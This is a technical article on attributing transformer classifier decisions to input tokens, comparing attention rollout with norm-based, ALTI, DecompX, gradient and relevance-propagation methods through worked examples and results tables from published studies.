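Attention rollout uses only attention weights and gives the residual connection a fixed share of one half. Researchers can replace both simplifications with measurements, because the same run of the model also produces the vectors that attention adds together. From 2020 onwards, a series of papers added the missing parts of the layer to the calculation one at a time. These additions change which words seem to contribute to the classification token and how much of its state each layer seems to supply.

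### Large weights on short vectors

Write $x_j$ for the hidden state of token $j$ as it enters a layer. Head $h$ multiplies that state by its value matrix and then by its part of the output matrix:

$$f^{h}(x_j)=\left(x_jW_V^{h}+b_V^{h}\right)W_O^{h}.$$

Apart from a constant bias, the attention output for the classification token is then a sum with one vector for each position:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_0=\sum_j z_{0\leftarrow j},\qquad z_{0\leftarrow j}=\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{0j}\,f^{h}(x_j).$$

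*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length (Euclidean norm) of these vectors. In a single head, this length is the attention weight times the length of $f(x_j)$, so a large weight on a short $f(x_j)$ changes the classification token very little.

Suppose one head gives the separator a weight of 0.7, "good" 0.2 and the classification token itself 0.1, and the transformed vectors have lengths 0.5, 5 and 2. The contributions then have lengths 0.35, 1.0 and 0.2, so "good" moves the state almost three times as far as the separator does, with less than a third of its weight. The lengths of the transformed vectors do vary this much in one head in layer 2 of BERT-base, from 0.96 to 12.66, but in an average head their standard deviation is only 22% of the mean.

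Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and vector lengths in a pretrained BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. For the separator, the two had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave it a high weight tended to apply that weight to a short vector. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These results support Clark and colleagues' earlier hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect.

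Common words also tend to have shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most frequent, had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector and only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mainly through the vectors, which rollout leaves out. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows that rollout in the pretrained encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA concentrates on a few unimportant tokens and looks much the same for different sentences.

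The correction affects estimates of depth in the collecting model. If the classification token attends only to the separator after layer 1, rollout estimates that just 0.05% of the token's layer 1 state remains after the next 11 layers. But if the separator's vectors are so short that they supply only 2% of each new state, the token keeps $0.98^{11}$, or 80%, of its layer 1 state.

Summing the heads' vectors also avoids the averaging that hides a single important head. In the relay model, the head that copies the verdict in layer 9 contributes its whole vector, and the other 11 heads outweigh it only if their vectors are long.

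### The measured mixing ratio

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, by the same group, adds the residual connection and the first layer normalisation. The residual connection simply adds $x_0$ to the classification token's own part. Normalisation looks harder to split, because it depends on the whole sum $y=\mathrm{Attn}_0+x_0$. But once $y$ is known, its standard deviation $s(y)$ is just a number, and each part $y_j$ of the sum can be normalised separately:

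$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\sum_j g_y(y_j)+\beta,\qquad g_y(y_j)=\frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma .$$

Here $m(y_j)$ is the mean of the entries of $y_j$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The split is exact. The mixing ratio compares the length of what other tokens supply with the length of what the token keeps:

$$r_0=\frac{\big\|\sum_{j\ne0}g_y(z_{0\leftarrow j})\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j\ne0}g_y(z_{0\leftarrow j})\big\|+\big\|g_y(z_{0\leftarrow0}+x_0)\big\|}.$$

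In the example, suppose the old state has length 5 and points the same way as the token's contribution to itself, giving a combined length of 5.2. The vectors from "good" and the separator add up to a length of 1.35 if they point the same way as each other, and 0.65 if they point in opposite directions. Without normalisation, the ratio is 21% in the first case and 11% in the second. Rollout would give 45% in both.

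For BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages, the average over all tokens and layers depends heavily on which parts of the layer the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | Average mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Lengths of weighted value vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights and a fixed residual share of one half | 48.6% |
| Lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% |
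| Lengths, the actual residual and the first normalisation | 18.8% |

The last figure is an average of values from 1.3% to 61.3%. This average hardly changes with the text (18.5% on SST-2) or the random seed (a mean of 17.5% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points across 25 separately trained models). It changes more with model size, and is 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large and 37.3% in a two-layer BERT.

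The paper gives several reasons for the low mixing ratio. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices together shrink a random vector to about 88% of its length, large attention weights often go to short vectors, and the learned $\gamma$ reduces attention's share a little further. The shrinking cannot be essential to a low ratio, because the same matrices in RoBERTa-base lengthen a random vector by 30%, and that model's mixing ratio is still only 16.2%.

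A separate breakdown by layer comes closer to measuring routing depth. Averaged over all tokens, the ratio tends to fall with depth. For the classification token, it peaks in the last or second-to-last layer of BERT-base and the smaller BERT models, but in the first layer of BERT-large and both RoBERTa models. The paper links the late mixing in BERT to next-sentence prediction, which RoBERTa's pretraining omits. BERT-large was also trained on next-sentence prediction, and its later layers also mix a relatively large amount into the token, although its peak is in the first layer.

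None of these models was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning gives the classification token a new task, so the token's profile may change. The ratio also measures how much content reaches the token, not whether the classification depends on that content.

### The second normalisation and the GlobEnc experiments

The next layer receives the hidden state only after the feed-forward block and a second normalisation. *GlobEnc* includes that normalisation and the residual connection around the feed-forward block. It leaves out the block's direct output, which is non-linear and has no exact split of this kind. Writing $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the two normalisations, each token's part of the new state is approximately

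$$\tilde{x}_{0\leftarrow j}\approx g_2\big(g_1(z_{0\leftarrow j}+[j=0]\,x_0)\big),$$

where $[j=0]$ is 1 for the classification token and 0 otherwise. The lengths of these vectors form one matrix per layer. GlobEnc multiplies the matrices as rollout does, without adding an identity matrix, because they already contain the residual.

The experiments used BERT-base models fine-tuned for SST-2, for MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and for HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for hate speech. The standard of comparison was gradient-times-input saliency. For the true class $c$ and the input embedding $e_j$ of token $j$, it is

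$$S_j=\left\|\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_j}\odot e_j\right\|_2 .$$

For each validation example, the researchers computed Spearman's correlation between these scores and the classification token's row after layer 12. The table gives the average correlations. Every row of the table uses rollout to combine the layers.

| Per-layer scores | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, fixed residual (ordinary rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
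| Weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, fixed residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Measuring the mixing ratio while leaving the attention weights unchanged raises the SST-2 correlation from −0.24 to 0.19. Using vector lengths raises it more, and the two changes together account for nearly all of the final score. The pattern is the same for BERT-large, where the SST-2 correlation rises from −0.25 to 0.83, and for ELECTRA-base, where it rises from −0.37 to 0.64.

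The negative value for ordinary rollout conflicts with the weak positive correlation that Abnar and Zuidema found on the same dataset. They used DistilBERT and a gradient score that does not multiply by the input, so even the sign of rollout's correlation with gradients seems to depend on the choice of model and gradient score.

Including the first normalisation lowers the correlation in the table from 0.73 to −0.21, even though it is a real part of the model. Dividing by $s(y)$ cannot be the reason, because it scales every part of the row equally and leaves their proportions unchanged. The cause must be the subtraction of the mean, the learned scale $\gamma$, or both. In BERT, a few entries of $\gamma$ lie more than three standard deviations from the average, and *GlobEnc* reports a strong negative correlation between these outliers in the two normalisations. The second normalisation therefore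 tends to reduce the entries that the first enlarges.

An example with two-entry vectors shows how this could reverse a ranking. Let "good" contribute $(2,\,0.1)$ and "the" contribute $(0.5,\,0.4)$, with lengths 2.0 and 0.64. If the first $\gamma$ is $(1,\,10)$, the contributions become $(2,\,1)$ and $(0.5,\,4)$, with lengths 2.24 and 4.03, so "the" is now longer. If the second $\gamma$ is $(1,\,0.1)$, the original order returns. A calculation that stops after the first normalisation misses this second rescaling, so it measures length on a different scale from the next layer's input.

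*GlobEnc* presents the cancellation of outliers as speculation and does not test it by leaving those entries out. It does rule out multiplying across layers as the cause of the poor fit. On 256 SST-2 examples, the researchers compared single-layer scores with gradients between neighbouring layers, and the version with only the first normalisation still fitted poorly.

### ALTI: distance to the output

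Published at about the same time, a method called ALTI casts doubt on whether the second normalisation is needed at all. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, use the same split of the attention block, up to the first normalisation. They object to length as a measure because it ignores direction, and because squaring the entries lets a few outlier dimensions dominate. ALTI instead asks how close each part comes to the whole. With $y_i$ now standing for the output of the attention block and $T_i(x_j)$ for token $j$'s part of it,

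$$d_{ij}=\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-d_{ik})} ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute entries. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of $c_{ij}$.

Suppose "good" contributes $(3,\,0)$, "film" $(1,\,4)$ and "not" $(0,\,-3)$, so that the output is $(4,\,1)$, with absolute sum 5. The distances to the output are 2 for "good", 6 for "film" and 8 for "not". Only "good" is closer than 5, so it gets the whole score. "Film" has the longest vector, but "not" cancels most of it, so a score of zero is sensible. The zero for "not" is a weakness, because without that word the output would be $(4,\,4)$. It occurs because the score measures how closely each part resembles the output, so a word that opposes the others can score zero even when it changes the result.

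Ferrando and colleagues tested the methods by removing the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of the text, and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability, which is called comprehensiveness. The table shows their results for BERT, where higher values are better. The verb-agreement model makes its prediction at a masked verb instead of the classification token.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb agreement |
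|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Lengths, residual and first normalisation | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

The collapse after the first normalisation is much milder here. Leaving out the second normalisation lowers the score by 0.04 on SST-2 and 0.06 on IMDB, and the simpler version does slightly better on verb agreement. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference. The second normalisation therefore seems to correct a flaw in length as a measure more than it supplies missing information about where content goes. The main gain comes from replacing length with distance. A version of ALTI that squares the entries still scores 0.300 on SST-2.

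ALTI's rankings also varied less than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in random seed. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI leaves out the classification head and so can't explain why a model predicts one class rather than another.

### DecompX: vectors instead of scores

Even with better per-layer scores, rollout cannot account for contributions that cancel each other. Suppose "good" contributes $(2,\,0)$ to the classification token through its own position and $(-2,\,0)$ through "film". These sum to zero, so "good" has no effect on the final state, but rollout gives it credit for both routes because it multiplies and adds positive numbers.

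Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors themselves. After every layer, they store each hidden state as a sum with one vector per input token, $h_i^{(l)}=\sum_k h^{(l)}_{i\Leftarrow k}$, and pass every part through the next layer separately. Attention, residual and normalisation split as before. For the feed-forward block, they replace the activation function $\phi$ with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output for the input that actually occurred:

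$$\phi(\zeta)=\theta\,\zeta,\qquad \theta=\frac{\phi(\zeta)}{\zeta}.$$

Each part of $\zeta$ is multiplied by the same slope $\theta$, so the parts still add up to the correct output. The learned biases, which belong to no token, are divided among the parts in proportion to how strongly each part aligns with them. The classification head is split in the same way, so the score of class $c$ is $y_c=\sum_k y_{c\Leftarrow k}$, where $y_{c\Leftarrow k}$ is positive if token $k$ supports the class and negative if it counts against it.

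The sum is exact, but it describes the run that took place and does not predict what would happen if a word were removed. Suppose a feed-forward unit receives 5 from "good" and −3 from "not", a total of 2. BERT's activation function turns this into 1.95, so DecompX credits "good" with 4.89 and "not" with −2.93. Without "good", the unit would receive −3 and return almost 0, a fall of only 1.96. DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed, so if "not" affects the prediction by changing where another token attends, DecompX does not count that effect. Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI have the same limitation. Gradient-times-input does not, because the gradient also passes through the queries and keys that set the attention weights. *Value Zeroing*, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced, intervenes on the value vectors instead, and the section "Removing tokens and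 cutting attention" describes it.

Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability over all masking levels.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
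| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Keeping only the top 10% of tokens on SST-2 reduced accuracy by 2.64 points from 92.89%. The drop was 7.34 points with the next best vector-based method and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

Part of this lead probably comes from the sign of DecompX's scores. DecompX is the only method in the table that distinguishes words that support the predicted class from words that oppose it, since the gradient scores here are also unsigned lengths. An unsigned method can rank a word highly because it opposes the prediction, and masking that word raises the predicted class's probability when a good ranking should lower it. The ablation fits this explanation, because removing the classification head hurt DecompX more than removing the feed-forward block or the biases. The vectors also matter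 by themselves, since even without the head, carrying them through the layers beat combining their lengths with rollout.

### Changes since 2025

Researchers still use ordinary rollout despite these corrections. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists it and relevance propagation as the two standard choices for transformers. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) applies ordinary rollout to a BERT classifier.

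*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) changes only one of rollout's assumptions, measuring the residual share from the lengths of the vectors instead of fixing it at half. It compares how rollout and gradients distribute influence over the positions of a 256-token text, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions match. On one web-text dataset, the fixed share gave distances of 0.63 for falcon-rw-7b and 0.58 for mpt-7b, barely better than the 0.66 and 0.62 with no residual. The measured share reduced them to 0.03 and 0.15. Both models are decoders, in which attention concentrates on the first token, so the gain in an encoder may be smaller.

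*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) makes the other correction, for value vectors, in a video transformer that estimates a person's pulse from their skin. It multiplies each token's rollout score by the factor by which the value projection changes the length of that token's vector. This raised the median share of attribution that fell on skin from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share rose in all 141 clips. Multiplying the result by a gradient mask from the last layer raised the median to 0.83. Skin coverage is a measure of plausibility, however, and on a separate test of faithfulness, ordinary rollout did about as well as raw attention.

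Like DecompX, other successors split the computation itself. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), which uses token attribution to shorten prompts for large language models, describes DecompX as a remedy for GlobEnc's loss of information between layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares and extends two methods. One is a version of ALTI that redistributes the output score, and the other is relevance propagation, which works backwards from the same score. Both explain what produced a particular prediction rather than what a token's state contains.

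### Do the decisive words emerge early?

*GlobEnc* also follows the classification token through the layers. In its example maps for SST-2, the token draws mostly on itself in the first few layers, then shifts to sentiment words such as "meaningful" in one review and "waste" in another. Averages over the whole validation set show at which layer the ranking starts to agree with saliency.

| Scores for the classification token, SST-2 | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
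|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, each layer alone | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Whole layer, combined by rollout (GlobEnc) | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Lengths without residual, combined by rollout | −0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

*GlobEnc* concludes that BERT identifies the decisive tokens within the first few layers and that the last ones make only minor adjustments.

The low start is partly mechanical. In layer 1, the classification token has the same vector in every input, so its query is always the same. The relative attention a head gives two words therefore depends only on those words and their positions. A "not" before "good" cannot yet increase the attention to "good" relative to another word. The early self-reliance also follows largely from the low mixing ratio. At 18.8% per layer, a token would still hold about half of its original content after three layers, regardless of the sentence.

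The plateau is also weak evidence that the model has found its decisive words. Scores in the bottom row of the table, where the method ignores the residual connection, have also stopped rising by layer 6, at a much lower level. If both plateaus marked the point where the model had found those words, the two methods should identify the same words, but they don't. A simpler explanation is that rollout combines matrix rows that grow more alike with depth, so later layers change the ranking less and less.

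Nor does a stable correlation prove a stable ranking. If two rankings correlate with a third at $a$ and $b$, their correlation with each other can be as low as

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} .$$

For a single sentence with values of 0.74 and 0.77, that is 0.14. The rankings at layers 6 and 12 are probably much closer than this, since the second builds on the first, but only a direct comparison would show it.

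Even if the token ranking stopped changing, the model's decision might not be settled. In "The film was not good", both "not" and "good" could lead the ranking from layer 3 onwards while the feed-forward blocks of the collecting model keep combining them until layer 7. The ranking would be the same whether the state at that point favoured "positive" or "negative", because GlobEnc's scores have no sign and do not use the classification head. *GlobEnc* cautions that the order of the tokens does not necessarily imply the final decision, which may still change.

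Saliency is also a limited benchmark because it is the gradient of the final class score, so it gives one value per word for the whole model and cannot show what the model has computed by layer 6. Its faithfulness is also in dispute, as the section "What attention weights can and cannot explain" discusses. In tests by Modarressi and colleagues, GlobEnc and gradient-times-input scored almost the same on SST-2 (0.307 and 0.310), as one would expect of two methods that rank words alike. ALTI and DecompX both scored better. GlobEnc's high agreement with saliency may therefore partly reflect shared errors.

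## Attribution for a particular class with gradients and relevance propagation

Attention rollout gives the same map for every class, and its scores have no sign, so a word that counts against a class can rank as high as a word that supports it. Including the class score in the calculation addresses both problems, and the simplest way to include it is with a gradient.

Take the last layer of a 12-layer encoder, and ignore normalisation and the feed-forward block. If $w_c$ is the row of the classification head for class $c$, and $f^h(x_j)$ is the vector that head $h$ would add for token $j$, then

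$$y_c = w_c\cdot x_0+\sum_h\sum_j \alpha^h_{0j}\,w_c\cdot f^h(x_j),\qquad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \alpha^h_{0j}}=w_c\cdot f^h(x_j).$$

The gradient of an attention weight therefore depends on the value vector and the class, and rollout uses neither. Suppose one head gives the separator a weight of 0.5, "good" 0.3 and "not" 0.2, and the gradients of the "negative" score with respect to these weights are 0.1, −1 and 4. Weight times gradient is 0.05 for the separator, −0.3 for "good" and 0.8 for "not". If the classifier's row for "positive" is the exact opposite of its row for "negative", all three products change sign for "positive". Rollout would rank the separator first for both classes.

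### Gradient-weighted rollout

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combine these gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a fixed amount of relevance at the chosen class and passes it back towards the input. At each step, every output divides its relevance $R_i$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

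$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_jw_{ji}}{\sum_k x_kw_{ki}}\,R_i .$$

The total relevance stays the same from step to step, a property called conservation. Chefer and colleagues use only the positive contributions in this formula and add a correction for two transformer operations that cause problems.

Relevance propagation runs into problems at the residual connection and at the product of attention weights and values. At the residual connection, if the old state has 148.4 in some entry and the attention output has −147.4, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 148.4 and −147.4. The total is right, but such large values soon outweigh all the others. In the product, the contributions of either factor add up to the whole output, so each factor receives the full relevance and the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues rescale both sides so that their totals are never negative and add up to the original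 relevance. In the residual example, the two parts get 0.502 and 0.498. This keeps the numbers small, but it gives positive relevance to the attention output, which lowered the sum.

Each attention weight now has a gradient $\nabla\alpha$ and a relevance $R$. Their product takes the place of the attention weight in rollout:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+E^{(l)},\qquad E^{(l)}=\frac1H\sum_h\left(\nabla\alpha^{(l,h)}\odot R^{(l,h)}\right)^+,\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)} .$$

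The plus sign sets values below zero to zero, so the map for the class "negative" shows only evidence for that class. Seeing the evidence against it requires computing a second map for "positive".

The rows of $\bar A^{(l)}$ need not sum to 1, which changes what the product implies about depth. Expanding it gives

$$C=I+\sum_l E^{(l)}+\sum_{l>m}E^{(l)}E^{(m)}+\dots$$

If the entries of $E^{(l)}$ are small, the first sum dominates and each layer contributes according to the size of its own scores, whereas ordinary rollout fixes each layer's share in advance. But indirect routes then almost disappear. In the relay model, "not" reaches the classification token only through "good". If both steps have a score of 0.05, "good" gets 0.05 and "not" gets 0.0025, even though the classification depends on both words.

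Each layer's score is the classification token's row of $E^{(l)}$ before multiplication, so it is easy to recover. Chefer and colleagues tested two such rows in a 12-layer image classifier. They gradually masked the highest-scoring pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The last layer alone scored 18.01, close to the full method's 17.03, while layer 2 alone scored 27.33. These results are consistent with class evidence reaching the class token late, but two layers are too few to locate the change.

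Starting a calculation from one class does not always produce a map specific to that class. In the same masking test, standard LRP scored 41.94 when explaining the predicted class and 41.93 when explaining the correct class. Gradient-weighted rollout improved from 17.03 to 16.04 with the same change. Later versions are often simpler. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) weights attention by gradients to compare two ways of training a bird classifier, and also uses plain rollout. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps the relevance step but restricts it to heads that it identifies as important.

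### Self-attention attribution

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a value, which can differ greatly from the effect of setting that value to zero. Suppose the class score rises as $2\alpha$ with an attention weight $\alpha$ until it reaches 1, and then stays there. At $\alpha=0.8$ the score has saturated, so the gradient is zero, yet setting the weight to zero would reduce the score from 1 to 0. The softmax at the output also causes saturation, since the gradient of a class probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is below 0.01 when $p=0.99$. Using the score before the softmax removes this cause.

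Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with saturation more generally by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply it to attention weights. They scale all the attention matrices of one layer from zero to their actual values and compute, for each head,

$$\mathrm{Attr}^{(l,h)}=\alpha^{(l,h)}\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\!\left(t\,\alpha^{(l)}\right)}{\partial\alpha^{(l,h)}}\,dt\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^{(l,h)}}{20}\odot\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\alpha^{(l)}\right)}{\partial\alpha^{(l,h)}} .$$

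In the example, the sum over 20 steps gives 0.96 where the exact answer is 1 and the ordinary gradient gives 0.

Each layer gets its own scores, and summing them over the heads gives one matrix per layer. The entries of a layer's matrix add up to $F(\alpha^{(l)})-F(0)$, the change in the output when that layer's attention goes from zero to its actual values. Because this total measures the effect of an intervention, it is closer to causal depth than anything rollout provides. Like other single-layer interventions, it can miss classification information that either of two layers could supply alone, because both layers would then have totals near zero. The path from zero also passes through attention rows that sum to less than 1, which never occur when the model runs normally.

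Hao and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base fine-tuned for four tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI. For one sentence pair that the model labelled a contradiction, the separator had large attention weights but small attribution scores in one head. The highest attribution scores linked "don't" in one sentence with "I know" in the other.

To study depth, they connected the strongest pairs of tokens into a tree and measured how far apart the tokens in each pair were.

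| Task | Short distances | Longer distances |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | Layers 1–2 and 6–8 | Layers 10–12 |
| SST-2 (single sentences) | Lowest layers | Distance increases with every layer |

They conclude that models for sentence pairs tend to encode each sentence locally before matching the two. In one film review from SST-2, content from the first half of the sentence collects at "has" and content from the second half at "spirit". Both then reach "matched" and, from there, the classification token. This looks like the relay model, in which ordinary tokens combine the evidence first.

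However, part of this picture is built into the algorithm. Below the last layer, it keeps every pair whose score exceeds 40% of the highest score in that layer, so a layer that hardly affects the output can still supply candidates. Its final step always connects the classification token, in the last layer, to every token in the tree. The tree would end the same way even if the classification token had collected everything by layer 3. Hao and colleagues report that almost all of the classification token's links in the last layer had positive scores. This is better evidence that the token collects information late, although they don't compare those links with the token's links in earlier layers.

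Their head-pruning test checks whether the scores identify heads that the model needs. They took each head's highest attribution score, averaged it over 200 examples, and removed the lowest-ranked heads first. With 10% of the heads left on MNLI, about 14 of 144, accuracy was about 60%. An earlier method, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss at the weight's actual value, gave about 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The two methods otherwise performed similarly, so the integral seems to help most when few heads remain. The most important heads were largely the same for three tasks that compare sentences but different for SST-2, so a depth profile from one kind of task may not apply to another.

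Another pruning test is harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues ranked the heads within each layer by their attribution to the correct label. Accuracy fell drastically when they removed the top two heads in every layer, and was nearly 97% when they kept them. That is higher than the unpruned models' accuracy on any class in the four datasets, probably because the ranking used the correct labels.

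A tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution, applies a related method called layer conductance to a BERT model for question answering. The method integrates gradients along a path from padding tokens to the real words and records how much of the effect passes through each position in each layer. For one question, the attribution of "what" rose from layer 1 to layer 10, while the attribution of the answer's first word rose most in the last two layers. The whole effect must pass through every layer, so the layer totals are equal and only the distribution over positions can change with depth.

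### AttCAT and scores that fade with depth

Gradients can also be taken with respect to hidden states. Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, multiply each token's state by the gradient of the class score, weight the result by the token's attention weights, average over the heads and add up the layers:

$$\mathrm{AttCAT}_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1H\sum_h\alpha_i^{(l,h)}\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^{(l)}}\odot h_i^{(l)}\right).$$

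The scores are signed, and each layer's score is available before the scores are summed across layers. For "i do not like this movie", which the model classifies as negative, the totals are 0.72 for "not" and −0.37 for "like". The scores for "not" in individual layers are as follows.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
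| "not" | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Qiang and colleagues explain the fading by saying that token states become more similar in deep layers. The zero at the end has a simpler cause. The classification head does not use the state of "not" after layer 12, so the gradient for that state is exactly zero.

The last zero is therefore uninformative, but an earlier decline can be useful, because an ordinary token has a gradient after layer $l$ only if a later layer still uses its state. In the relay model, the score of "good" would drop to zero after layer 9, once the classification token has copied the verdict. The values for "not" suggest that the model had mostly finished using that position by about layer 10, but they come from a single sentence and also depend on the attention weights in the formula.

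The sum over layers is harder to justify because it makes AttCAT's total depend partly on how long evidence stays at a word's own position. AttCAT counts evidence six times if it stays there for six layers, but only twice if it moves after two. In the relay model, the position of "good" holds the verdict from layer 3 to layer 8, so it would probably outscore "not", whose content has already moved.

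### Which layer's saliency names the right words

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, ask directly which layers give the most task-specific saliency. They start from Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, and compute the score of position $i$ after layer $l$ by multiplying each of its $K$ entries by the gradient:

$$s_i^{(l)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_{ik}^{(l)}}\,h_{ik}^{(l)}\right).$$

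ReLU sets negative sums to zero. In the layers above the input, each position holds a mixture of information from different words, so a high score there doesn't show which word was responsible.

Hou and Castanon assign the scores to words using the language-model head, the part of a pretrained encoder that predicts masked words from final states. They apply the head to the states after layer $l$, which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position, and keep only the words that occur in the input. If the head gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "not" 0.3 at some position, "good" receives 0.6 of that position's score and "not" 0.3. A threshold can limit each position to its most probable words. The method needs one backward pass and no extra training.

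Hou and Castanon fine-tuned the 12-layer RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on the four topics of AG News. They then measured the area under the accuracy curve in two tests. In the hiding test, they masked words in order of importance, so a lower area is better. In the revealing test, they started with a fully masked text and revealed the most important words first, so a higher area is better.

| Scores from | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
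|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings, not decoded | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | – | – |
| Layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Layer 9 | – | – | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

Hou and Castanon selected layer 7 as the best for SST-2 and layer 6 for AG News. On AG News, some slower methods do better still, including one based on Shapley values, which scores 0.905 for revealing and 0.567 for hiding. The competing methods for SST-2 ran on RoBERTa-large, a larger model, so their scores are not directly comparable.

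The words from the middle layers were also more specific to one class. The two SST-2 classes shared none of their 50 top words when the words came from layer 7. With integrated gradients, "dumb", "creepy", "stupid" and "tedious" were among the top words for both positive and negative reviews.

Hou and Castanon conclude that information in the later layers matters more for classification, because a score at layer 7 uses only the layers above it. But the state after layer 7 already reflects the computation of the first seven layers, so the score does not isolate the contribution of the later ones. The method should also produce a peak in the middle layers of most encoders, because the gradient is noisy near the input, after passing through many layers, and small for ordinary tokens near the top.

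This comparison also does not separate the effect of depth from that of decoding, since all the scores except those for the embeddings are decoded. Hou and Castanon also tried a plain gradient in place of Grad-CAM. On AG News, layer 6 still beat the embeddings in both tests (0.891 against 0.883 for revealing and 0.716 against 0.765 for hiding), but layer 7 did worse in both, which a general advantage of later layers would not explain.

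The result does support the narrower conclusion that if the scores at layer 7 come mainly from ordinary tokens, some routing must happen after that layer, because those tokens still hold content that a later layer will use for the class. Testing this would require separate totals for the classification token and the other tokens, since the method sums over all positions.

### Relevance that adds up to the class score

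The class score also depends on bias terms, which belong to no word. Suppose a unit receives 3 from "not", −1 from "good" and 2 from its bias, for a total of 4. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2. LRP gives the same result if it divides by the full output, including the bias. *Playing the network backward* (2026) accordingly describes relevance as conserved except for the part absorbed by biases and by stabilisers, which are small numbers added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If LRP divides by the sum of the words' contributions instead, it gives 6 and −2, which add up to 4 only because the bias's contribution has been distributed between the words.

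Several methods address the problem of bias terms. Integrated gradients explain the difference between the input's score and a baseline's score, so a constant bias in the final score cancels out. FullGrad, which Chefer and colleagues describe, adds a separate gradient term for the biases, and DecompX divides the biases among the tokens.

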